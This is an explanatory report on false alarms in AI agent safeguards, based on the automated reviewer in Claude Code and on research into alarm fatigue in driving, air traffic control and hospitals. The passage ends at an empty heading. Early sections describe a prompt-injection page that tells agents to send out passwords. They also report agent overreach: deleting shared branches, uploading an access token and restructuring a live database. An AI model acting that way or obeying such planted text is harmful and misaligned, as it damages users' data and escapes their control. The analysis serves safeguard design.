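# False alarms in AI agent safeguards: how often users tolerate them, how to design them, and why users switch them off

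## What safeguards in AI agents do, and why most of their alarms are false

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, carries out a task by acting on a computer as well as writing text. It takes a step, such as reading a file, running a command, searching the web, sending a message or spending money, then uses the result to choose the next one. Each step is a tool call, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as "run this command" or "open this page", and ordinary software executes it. Most safeguards for agents act after the model writes the request and before the software executes it.

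A safety intervention is any act of a safeguard that asks about, delays, warns of or blocks something the agent is about to do. Safeguards are needed because agents sometimes overreach, meaning they go beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its programming agent, Claude Code: the agent deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database.

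Most of what an agent does is harmless, such as listing a directory, running a test, or installing a package that the project already uses. A safeguard that intervenes before one of these actions raises a false alarm. Harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones that false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones, even when the safeguard intervenes in only a small fraction of the harmless actions and most of the dangerous ones.

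### The ways a safeguard can step in

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to "fix the failing date test, tidy up the old branches and share the script with the team." (A branch is a parallel version of a project's code, kept on the programmer's machine, on a shared server, or both.) The agent first reads the project's files. Reading changes nothing, and Claude Code allows it without a check.

Next the agent tries to run a command to start the tests. In Claude Code's manual mode, this triggers a permission prompt, a request that the user allow or deny one action before it runs. The agent waits until the user answers.

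The test still fails, so the agent fetches a web page about date formats. Someone has planted an instruction on that page for any agent that reads it to send the project's passwords to an outside address, an attack called prompt injection. Claude Code scans what tools return and flags suspicious text, so the agent gets a warning before it reads the instruction. A warning doesn't block anything by itself, whether it goes to the agent or, as in other products, to the user.

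The agent then lists the branches on the shared server, picks the ones that look old and issues a command to delete them all. Anthropic describes almost exactly this case as one its safeguard should block, since the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An automated reviewer, a model that judges each of the agent's actions in place of the user, makes the decision. It can block the command without asking the user anything. The agent receives the denial, with the reason, as the result of its tool call and tries another way, perhaps by deleting only local branches.

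An agent that keeps running into blocks may have misunderstood its task, or an attacker may be steering it. Claude Code therefore pauses the session after three denials in a row, or twenty in total, and brings in the user. If no user is present, the process ends.

Finally, the agent tries to share the script by posting it on a public website, and the reviewer refuses. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Such a refusal is close to a hard stop, a block that the user cannot override, though in this product the user can still leave the mode or run the command by hand.

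The effect of a mistaken intervention depends on its type. A needless prompt takes the user's attention. A needless silent block makes the agent try once more, and the user may never hear of it. A needless refusal can leave the task undone or make the user find another way to do it. Counts of false alarms don't distinguish between these effects, so it helps to keep in mind which kind of intervention a given count refers to.

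### Four outcomes, and the formula for precision

Whatever kind of intervention a safeguard uses, there are four possible outcomes, because an action is either dangerous or harmless and the safeguard either intervenes or does not.

| | The safeguard steps in | The safeguard lets the action run |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous action** | Correct block | Miss |
| **Harmless action that the user wanted** | False positive | Correct pass |

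Two rates describe how well a safeguard separates harmless actions from dangerous ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops or queries. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. A tester can measure both by running the safeguard on a set of harmless actions and a set of dangerous ones, without knowing how often dangerous actions occur in practice.

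The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous. It depends far more on the agent, the task and the surroundings than on the safeguard. Precision is the share of interventions that concern a dangerous action, and it depends on both the base rate and the safeguard. When the agent stops, the user wants to know how likely it is that something is really wrong, and precision measures that likelihood.

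Psychologists who study alarms call precision the positive predictive value. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, define it as the number of hits divided by hits plus false alarms. It deserves more attention than the other rates because, as they observe, people who work with an alarm can form a fair picture of its predictive value from experience, but not of its hit rate or false-alarm rate. A user of an agent sees the safeguard's interventions and whether they were worth having, but never sees the thousands of harmless actions it let through.

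Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The numerator is the share of all actions that are dangerous and that the safeguard catches. The denominator is that share plus the share of actions that are harmless but that the safeguard stops. When *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is nearly 1, so the second term can easily be much larger than the first.

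### What the formula gives for a coding agent

If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, 10,000 actions would include 10 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. This example uses error rates that Anthropic published for the automated reviewer in Claude Code. The complete reviewer wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. Its quick first filter alone wrongly flags 8.5% and misses 6.6%.

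The complete reviewer catches about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions (83%) and stops about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones (0.4%). About 8 of its 48 or so interventions are correct, so its precision is about 17%. The quick filter catches about 9 of the dangerous actions and stops 849 harmless ones, so its precision is about 1%.

| Assumed base rate | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Correct blocks per 10,000 actions | False blocks per 10,000 actions | Precision |
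|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 17% | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.5% | 6.6% | 9 | 849 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% | 17% | 83 | 40 | 68% |

The base rates in the table are assumptions, because neither of Anthropic's two articles gives the share of agent actions that are dangerous. This share greatly affects the results. In the last row, dangerous actions are ten times as common, and the share of the reviewer's alarms that are correct rises from one in six to two in three, even though its error rates are the same.

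The miss rate is also uncertain, but this affects precision much less. Anthropic measured it on only 52 real cases of overreach, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9% and 30%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 18% at the low end of that range and 15% at the high end. Even a reviewer that missed nothing would reach only 20% if it still stopped 0.4% of harmless actions. For half its alarms to be correct, the reviewer in the first row would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.08%, or roughly one harmless action in 1,200.

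Comparing the first two rows also shows the effect of extra caution. Per 10,000 actions, the quick filter catches about one more dangerous action than the complete reviewer and stops about 810 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the one action would have destroyed and how disruptive each interruption is. But if the user is asked about every one of those blocks, the extra caution is a poor use of their attention.

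A permission prompt before every command is the extreme case. It flags every harmless action, so its false-positive rate is 100%, and its precision equals the base rate of 10 dangerous actions in 10,000. It also flags every dangerous action, but protection depends entirely on the person answering, who sees 999 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

Overall accuracy, which people tend to look at first, does not show any of this. The complete reviewer makes about 42 mistakes in 10,000 actions (40 false blocks and 2 misses), so it is 99.6% accurate. A safeguard that never blocked anything would make 10 mistakes and be 99.9% accurate.

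Designers can raise precision without improving the reviewer by exempting actions that cannot do harm. Claude Code, for example, skips review for file reads and for edits inside the project folder. Suppose such a rule removes nine in ten actions but none of the dangerous ones. The base rate of dangerous actions among the rest rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and precision rises from 17% to 68% if the false-positive rate stays the same. That rate may rise, however, because the actions a simple rule can clear are the easy ones. A reviewer left with only shell commands and network requests will probably err more often than it did on the full mixture.

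### Car crashes and computer break-ins

This reasoning predates AI agents. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied it to devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Engineers had by then built sensitive detectors with low false-alarm rates, but because collisions are rare, only a small proportion of alarms might signal a real one. The paper also noted that drivers had disliked false warnings from other technologies.

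Three years later, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the argument to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, the test will almost certainly flag the one who is ill, but it will also flag about 100 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

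Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records and suffers two attempted break-ins a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. That makes 20 relevant records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms would be real. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. With perfect detection but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would fall to about 2%, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

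He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his scenario, while a few came close to what it required. His base rate was also an assumption, as he acknowledged. It is fifty times lower than the 1 in 1,000 in the agent example, so his problem is harder than an agent reviewer's if the assumed figure for agents is roughly right.

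Axelsson had less evidence on how much precision is enough. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. Manzey and colleagues remark that in real workplaces, devices whose alarms are mostly false are much more common than devices whose alarms are mostly true. If both are right, many alarms now in service have already lost the trust of the people meant to act on them. Axelsson also cites a 1948 source for the advice that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are more used to false alarms and more likely to be lax.

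### From a rate per action to a working day

A false-positive rate of 0.4% is negligible for a single action, but false blocks add up over a session. If a reviewer checks 200 actions, all of them harmless, the chance that it passes every one is 0.996^200, or about 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one false block. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, the same session would contain 17 false blocks on average.

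This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they probably are not. A reviewer that misclassifies a company's own file server as an outside address will repeat the error at each upload. When errors cluster like this, the average number of false blocks per session stays the same, but more sessions have none and a few have many. Users in those few sessions see a false-block rate far above the published one.

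Bunching matters especially for pauses. If errors were independent, three false denials in a row would occur in roughly one in 80,000 sessions of this length. But after a false block, an agent often tries something similar, and the reviewer may well block that for the same reason. The 55% is the chance of a false *block*, which the user may notice only as a short delay if blocks are silent. If each block comes as a question, the user notices all of them.

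Few per-session figures have been published. Anthropic reports that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a denial by the reviewer, and it offers this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure doesn't establish this, because it doesn't separate correct denials from false ones. Even if every denial were false, a false-denial rate of 0.4% per reviewed action would produce the 10% figure in sessions of only about 26 reviewed actions. So Gusto's sessions may be short, false denials may cluster in some sessions, or the reviewer may have improved since Anthropic measured the rate.

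A false-alarm rate per action doesn't measure how many false alarms a user gets per hour. If an agent works twice as fast, or a user runs two agents side by side, the number per hour doubles while the rate per action stays the same. Axelsson expected something similar in his own field. He thought faster computers would write more log records, and doubted that break-ins would increase at the same pace. The definition of an action also matters. Claude Code treats a chain of several commands as one action. A safeguard that judged each command separately would have more chances to err over the same work, so of two products with the same advertised false-positive rate, one could interrupt its users several times as often as the other.

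### What repetition does to attention

Someone who moves into a house beside a railway line soon stops noticing the trains. This is habituation, the fading of attention to a signal that repeats without consequence. It happens without a decision to ignore the signal, whatever the person thinks of it.

Alarm fatigue is a broader term for a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Habituation may be part of the cause, but so may sound judgement. Manzey and colleagues treat the response to an alarm as a decision under uncertainty. On that view, a person who has learned that five alarms in six are false may be making a reasonable choice when they finish a sentence before looking up. A new colour or sound might win back attention that has faded, but it will do little for someone who has correctly concluded that the alarm is usually wrong. For that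 person, the alarm has to become more precise or checking it has to take less effort.

Approval fatigue is the same decline in people who answer many permission prompts. Anthropic describes it as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It is hard to measure because the records look the same whether a user reads a harmless request before allowing it or allows it unread. The records differ only when a request is dangerous, which happens once in a thousand actions at the assumed base rate.

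### Alarms that are right and still unwanted

A safeguard can also correctly flag a dangerous command without helping the user. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to overwrite the history of a branch that nobody else uses. A safeguard that flags the command as destructive is right, but the programmer already knew that. Another safeguard might stop a harmless formatting command after mistaking it for a deletion. Both interruptions are unwelcome, but the programmer can immediately see why the first one occurred.

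The first case counts as a correct block if the tester labels actions by their effects, but as a false positive if the tester labels them by what the user authorised. The same safeguard can therefore have two different, equally valid false-positive rates.

The distinction also affects how people react, and the clearest evidence again comes from driving. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, call an alarm "false" if it seems random to the driver, and "unnecessary" if the driver understands its cause but does not need to hear about it. They put 64 people in a driving simulator, in four groups of 16. One group had no warning system, one had an accurate system, and two had systems that sounded 17 times, 5 of them for a real hazard (a precision of 29%). For one of these last two groups, the other 12 alarms came at random. For the other,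 they came during visible events, such as a car manoeuvring into a parking space, that turned out not to require the driver to act.

Although precision was identical in those two groups, drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms trusted the system more. They rated their trust at 3.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.5 for drivers who had heard random alarms and 3.3 for the group with the accurate system. Drivers braked at 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the random ones. Part of that difference in braking is due to traffic, since an unnecessary alarm came with a vehicle one might reasonably brake for, and drivers who received no alarm at those moments sometimes braked too, though less often. The difference in trust is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that people will tolerate many unnecessary alarms as long as they can tell what set them off.

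How many alarms drivers will tolerate is a separate question. The simulator drive lasted about 27 minutes at 35 miles an hour, so these drivers heard roughly one alarm per mile. Lees and Lee cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles on real roads. A warning sounded about once per 100 miles, and nearly half of the warnings were false. Drivers who accept understandable alarms for half an hour in a laboratory may still tire of them over months of daily use. Lees and Lee list annoyance as a likely result of frequent unnecessary alarms.

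## How false alarms change behaviour in laboratory experiments

The drivers in Lees and Lee's simulator took less than half an hour to form an opinion of their warning system and adjust their braking to match. Most laboratory research on alarms studies this kind of learning. A person hears an alarm, responds or doesn't, finds out whether the danger was real, and adjusts how often and how fast they respond the next time. When false alarms make people slow or unwilling to respond to true ones, psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. The name comes from *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz about threats that are announced and then cancelled. Disaster planners worry about the same effect. The UCL Warning Research Centre's 2023 briefing note *False alarms and near misses* reports that warnings for hazards with a high share of false alarms become less effective over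 time at getting people to act early.

People seem to learn how much to trust an alarm by using it, and what they hear about it beforehand may matter little. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people ran a simulated warehouse over two or four days with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The experimenters led some people to expect a better aid and others a worse one, but neither expectation changed how often people followed its advice.

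In another experiment that Schuler describes, Hutchinson and colleagues gave people an aid for identifying underwater vessels and varied its reliability between 55% and 95%. People's use of the aid rose slowly when it started badly and improved, but fell by more when it started well and got worse. A safeguard that irritates its users in the first week may therefore have to work well for a long time before they rely on it again.

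### Compliance and reliance

People can trust an alarm system's warnings without trusting its silence, or the reverse. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested separating the two after an experiment in which people used a warning system poorly, whether or not its warnings were valid. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, as when a user stops to examine a command because the safeguard flagged it. Reliance is the tendency to refrain from acting while the alarm is silent, as when a user leaves the agent to work alone because the safeguard has flagged nothing.

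Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) works out how a perfectly rational person would respond. Compliance should depend on precision, the share of alarms that are right. Reliance should depend on the share of silences that are right, which psychologists call the negative predictive value. In the symbols of the precision formula, with *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, it is

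value of silence = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *bm*]

More false alarms lower precision but leave silence almost as trustworthy as before, so they should weaken only compliance. More misses make silence less trustworthy, so they should weaken reliance. At the assumed rate of one dangerous action in 1,000, the published error rates of Claude Code's reviewer imply that its alarms are right about 17% of the time and its silences about 99.98% of the time. Meyer's rational user would therefore doubt most of its alarms but still trust its silence.

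### Answering some alarms and ignoring the rest

If an alarm is right 70% of the time and the person hearing it cannot check it, responding to every alarm would be right 70% of the time. Most people instead respond at roughly the rate at which they expect alarms to be true, a habit called probability matching. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of their subjects did this. The other subjects, about 10%, responded to all alarms or to none. According to Schuler, these people ignored every alarm from a system that was 25% reliable and responded to every alarm from one that was 75% reliable.

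Matching, or answering alarms about as often as they are true, gives worse results than the better of answering every alarm and answering none. Someone who answers a random 70% of alarms that are 70% reliable is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, against 70% for someone who answers them all. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people match even when money is at stake and there is no pattern to exploit. When the experimenters described the strategy of always choosing the likelier option, many of these people agreed it was better. This suggests that matching is an intuition people could overrule but often don't.

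The calculation treats a missed danger and a needless response as equally bad, which is wrong for most safeguards. If an alarm is right 25% of the time, answering it is the better choice whenever a missed danger is more than three times as bad as a needless response. People who match their response rate to the alarm's accuracy would still ignore three quarters of these alarms, including three quarters of the true ones if they can't tell true from false.

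Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, with alarms whose precision ranged from 10% to 90%. According to Schuler's summary, when people could not see the underlying data, many ignored nearly every alarm if precision was 50% or lower. People ignored far fewer alarms when they could look at the data, even when looking took more effort. But when the experimenters made participants' other task harder, people began to ignore alarms again. So people who seem to have lost trust in alarms may sometimes just lack the time to check them.

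### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

A designer who can't remove errors can often trade false alarms for misses, or the reverse, by changing the alarm's sensitivity. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared the two kinds of error in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They divided 32 students into four groups. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them.

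One group had no aid. For the others, a synthetic voice announced failures of the gauge. One aid made no errors, another announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a third gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, and the experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were true | Average time to report a failure that the aid announced |
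|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 seconds |
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (no announcement) |

Misses did not affect compliance. Students whose aid had missed most failures reacted to its rare alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid. False alarms made students slower than those with no aid. The students who had false alarms still reported 93% of the failures that the voice announced, so they had not stopped listening. Dixon and colleagues think these students checked the gauge each time before answering, but the students still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

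A less expected result was that the students whose aid gave false alarms also had the highest average joystick error while it was silent. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alarm. Yet before any alarm had sounded, their average error was 243, compared with 182 in the group whose aid missed failures and between about 100 and 130 in the other two groups. The experiment could not establish a difference between the two faulty aids, but it did establish one between the false-alarm group and the group with a perfect aid. False alarms had apparently reduced reliance as well as compliance, whereas Meyer's rational user would have continued to rely on the aid's silence.

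Dixon and colleagues offer some explanations. People may conclude that an aid with many false alarms is bad at everything, because false alarms are obvious while misses may go unnoticed. The false alarms also added interruptions, which alone might have worsened performance on the joystick task. Or people may have been glancing at the gauge to prepare for the next alarm, though their slow responses are evidence against this.

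The groups had about eight students each, so this is weak evidence that false alarms are generally worse than misses, and other experiments suggest the opposite. Schuler describes one by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots did better with an alerting system that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made the two errors equally often. In another, Gérard and Manzey found that lowering the share of true alarms from 90% to 70% cut unchecked compliance by about 25%. A smaller drop in the share of true silences, from 98% to 93%, cut unchecked reliance by the same amount.

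These results conflict less than they seem to. People may react more strongly to a miss they know about than to a false alarm, but false alarms do more damage when they far outnumber misses and when nobody finds out about the misses.

### What the 70% figure means

The usual estimate is that an alarm must be about 70% reliable to be worth having. This figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. Schuler reports that they took 35 data points from 20 studies, compared people working with an imperfect aid with people working alone, and fitted a line to the results. According to that line, people did better with the aid than without it when its reliability was above about 70%, and worse when it was below.

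This well-known figure is only a rough guide. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, and the rest came from other things, such as task difficulty or the kind of error. An aid that is 60% reliable could well help in one setting, and one that is 80% reliable could do harm in another.

A bigger difficulty in applying the 2007 synthesis to AI agents is that its measure of reliability is the share of all cases, alarms and silences together, in which the aid is right. In a laboratory where half the trials contain a failure, an aid with low reliability usually also has low precision, meaning that few of its alarms are correct. When dangers are rare, an aid can have high reliability and low precision. The reviewer in the earlier example has reliability far above 70% and precision far below it, so the synthesis doesn't show whether such a reviewer helps or harms the person who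 answers its alarms.

Schuler's meta-analysis separates how people respond to alarms from how they respond when the system is silent. It covers 22 studies, published up to mid-2021, in which people did two tasks at once. For every 10-percentage-point rise in precision (the share of alarms that were correct), the share of alarms people followed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. When precision was below about 70%, people checked alarms more often than they followed them blindly.

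The match with the older 70% is probably a coincidence, since one number is the point where an aid starts to improve performance and the other is the point where people stop checking it. Only three of the studies measured how often people checked alarms, so the crossing point could easily change. But the meta-analysis improves on the simple cry-wolf account, because people who distrust an alarm don't necessarily ignore it. Many check it if they can, and false alarms then waste their time instead of making them less safe.

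### Alarms that people can explain

The drivers trusted a system with understandable but needless alarms far more than one with random alarms of the same precision. To account for this difference, which precision does not capture, Lees and Lee classify alarms by whether the designer intended an alarm in that situation, whether the user can see what set it off, and whether it was useful. An unnecessary alarm meets the first two criteria but not the third, while a false alarm meets none of them.

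The questions give eight possible kinds of alarm. Lees and Lee call an alarm incomprehensible if it is intended and useful but makes no sense to the person who hears it, and they expect that people who distrust the system may ignore it. An agent's safeguard would produce one if it correctly stopped the installation of a tampered software package but gave no reason, so that the user saw only a routine installation that had failed. The user would probably count this as a false alarm, although a tester would count it as a correct block. Lees and Lee tested only accurate, unnecessary and false alarms, so their claims about the other kinds are predictions.

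### Why people miss rare targets

Apart from any problem with the alarm, people are more likely to miss real dangers when they are rare, even if they look carefully at every case. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that searchers missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts.

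Missing a rare target in a visual search differs from missing a signal in the older vigilance experiments. Those signals came and went, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. In cancer screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays up until the reader chooses to move on. A permission prompt stays up too. Searchers miss rare targets partly because they move on sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and are quicker to answer that nothing is there.

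Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, separates two possible causes. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a target from a harmless item. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Suppose that the evidence from harmless items follows a bell curve, and that the evidence from targets follows another whose centre is 3 standard deviations higher. To make as few errors as possible, an observer should report a target when the evidence lies above the midpoint between the curves by more than

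ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / 3

where *p* is the share of items that are targets. If *p* is 50%, this is zero, and the observer misses about 7% of targets. If *p* is 1%, it is about 1.5, and the observer misses about half of them with eyesight as good as before.

On this account, we would expect someone who tries to be right as often as possible to miss rare targets. That is the wrong aim when one kind of error is disastrous. If missing a target is 99 times as bad as making a needless report, the best criterion at a prevalence of 1% returns to the midpoint. People at work usually aren't told such a ratio, and they learn from most of their experience that the answer is no.

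*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It too found that when targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

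In the meta-analysis, the shift was larger when people were told after each item whether they had been right, presumably because they learned from a long run of "correct, nothing there" how rare targets are. In recent experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only when people got this feedback.

Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people more careful, including forcing slower answers and adding a second searcher, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also produced more false alarms.

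### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

False alarms do not seem to make people less responsive in every setting. Air traffic controllers' screens warn them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts and classed 47% of them as false. Controllers at centres with a higher share of false alerts were no more likely to leave true alerts unanswered, no slower to answer them, and no more likely to let aircraft get too close. Controllers had often begun to deal with the problem before the alert appeared.

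The difference between the controllers and the students is probably mostly due to the controllers already watching the aircraft and having a separate view of where they are going. An alert therefore mostly confirms or contradicts something a controller knows, while the students with the hard gauge had to work out each answer from scratch. Controllers also have a stronger reason to check an alert, because ignoring one could lead to a collision, while the laboratory offered only a small bonus. Expertise must help controllers judge the traffic quickly, but it can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists and baggage screeners miss rare targets about as often as other people do.

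This study has limits as evidence because it compares centres that differ in other ways, and because about half of the alerts it describes were true, a precision that few safeguards for agents are likely to reach. Controllers elsewhere get a higher share of false or nuisance alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings in American en-route centres were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of a West African system and judged 313 of them false. Wickens and colleagues' result doesn't show whether people keep responding at such high rates.

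### From the laboratory to a permission prompt

A person who approves an agent's actions is in some ways in a worse position than the subjects of these experiments. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, 56% of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid were correct. If a safeguard required approval for every command, only 0.1% of its alerts would be correct at the assumed base rate, which is well outside the range tested. The fitted trends can't be reliably extrapolated that far, but nothing in the results suggests that people become more attentive when alerts are so rarely correct.

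Ignoring an alarm also works differently with permission prompts. In the laboratory, someone who ignores an alarm carries on with the other task. A permission prompt stops the agent until the user answers, so the quickest way to carry on is to approve. A user with low compliance would therefore click "allow" quickly, and the log would show an answer to every prompt.

People keep responding to alarms when they can check for themselves and have time to do it, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI agents. A programmer who knows the project and sees a command to delete a branch is a little like a controller watching the aircraft. Someone who has delegated a task they don't understand, or who is doing other work while the agent runs, is closer to the overloaded operators in Manzey and colleagues' last experiment. The second situation may be more common, since people often use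 agents so that they can do something else.

The effect of differences in feedback is harder to predict. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the screen flashed green or red after each trial, whereas a user who approves an upload of private data may never learn that it was a mistake. Based on Caruso and colleagues' work, this lack of feedback should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But a user who sees the agent finish its work may well take that as proof that the approval was right, which would feel the same as being correct.

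A lack of feedback about errors matters most for reliance. People in these experiments stopped relying on an aid when they discovered what it had missed. If an automated reviewer lets a harmful action through and the damage stays hidden, its user has no reason to start watching more closely.

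## Hospital alarms and drug alerts: what is ignored and what is heeded

A missed danger is more likely to be noticed afterwards in a hospital, because it can lead to a death that someone investigates. For more than twenty years, researchers have counted hospital alarms and recorded how staff respond.

Most of these counts concern bedside monitors or prescribing software. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a reading goes outside set limits. The nurse who hears it may be busy with another patient and can keep working while it sounds. Prescribing software checks each drug a doctor orders against the patient's record and may show a warning before the order goes through. The doctor then has to cancel the order or override the warning. Drug alerts are therefore much more like permission prompts than monitor alarms are.

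### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the 77 beds of five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

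Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms of six kinds that warn of abnormal heart rhythms, and judged 88.8% of them false. Movement caused some of the false alarms. Brushing teeth, for example, can produce a trace that looks like a deadly rhythm. One patient set off 45% of the 12,671 alarms, because their heartbeats gave a weak signal in most of the leads and the monitor failed to count them. Even if every alarm from this patient was false, about 80% of the others were false too. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review from 2020, reports that as many as 85 to 99% of intensive care alarms are false or clinically insignificant.

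Many of the true alarms did not require treatment either. The monitors sounded 3,861 times for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 of these alarms were true. One patient, whose implanted device stopped each episode, produced 334 of them. Of the other 168, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Excluding the 334 alarms from the patient with the device, precision was about 5% counting all true alarms, but only about 0.3% counting those that required treatment.

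Alarm settings also affect how often alarms sound. Another patient had an irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's limit of 130, and set off 211 alarms an hour for six days. The manufacturer's default limit was 150, and its default for this irregular rhythm was a silent message. The hospital had made both settings stricter. A nurse could have changed them back for this patient, but nobody did.

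### When staff stop responding

Drew and colleagues describe a patient at a prestigious American hospital who went into cardiac arrest in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a safety alert about alarms in 2013 and made alarm safety a national goal in 2014. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, both the Joint Commission and the Food and Drug Administration have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

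These attributions are partly guesswork. A nurse who doesn't remember an alarm may have stopped noticing alarms, but may also have been out of earshot or dealing with another emergency. Direct observation shows everyday behaviour better. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses in the intensive care units studied responded effectively to 39% of alarms, meaning they checked the alarm, interpreted it, and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. They silenced, ignored or switched off the rest without looking into the cause, or responded late. After receiving a training manual, they responded effectively to 47%. If most of the alarms were false, some of the "ineffective" responses were probably sensible, so these percentages don't measure how many patients were at risk.

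*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review of devices that monitor patients continuously, found that 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts reported mostly negative effects. In some cases, staff had deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience with them had exhausted the nurses.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

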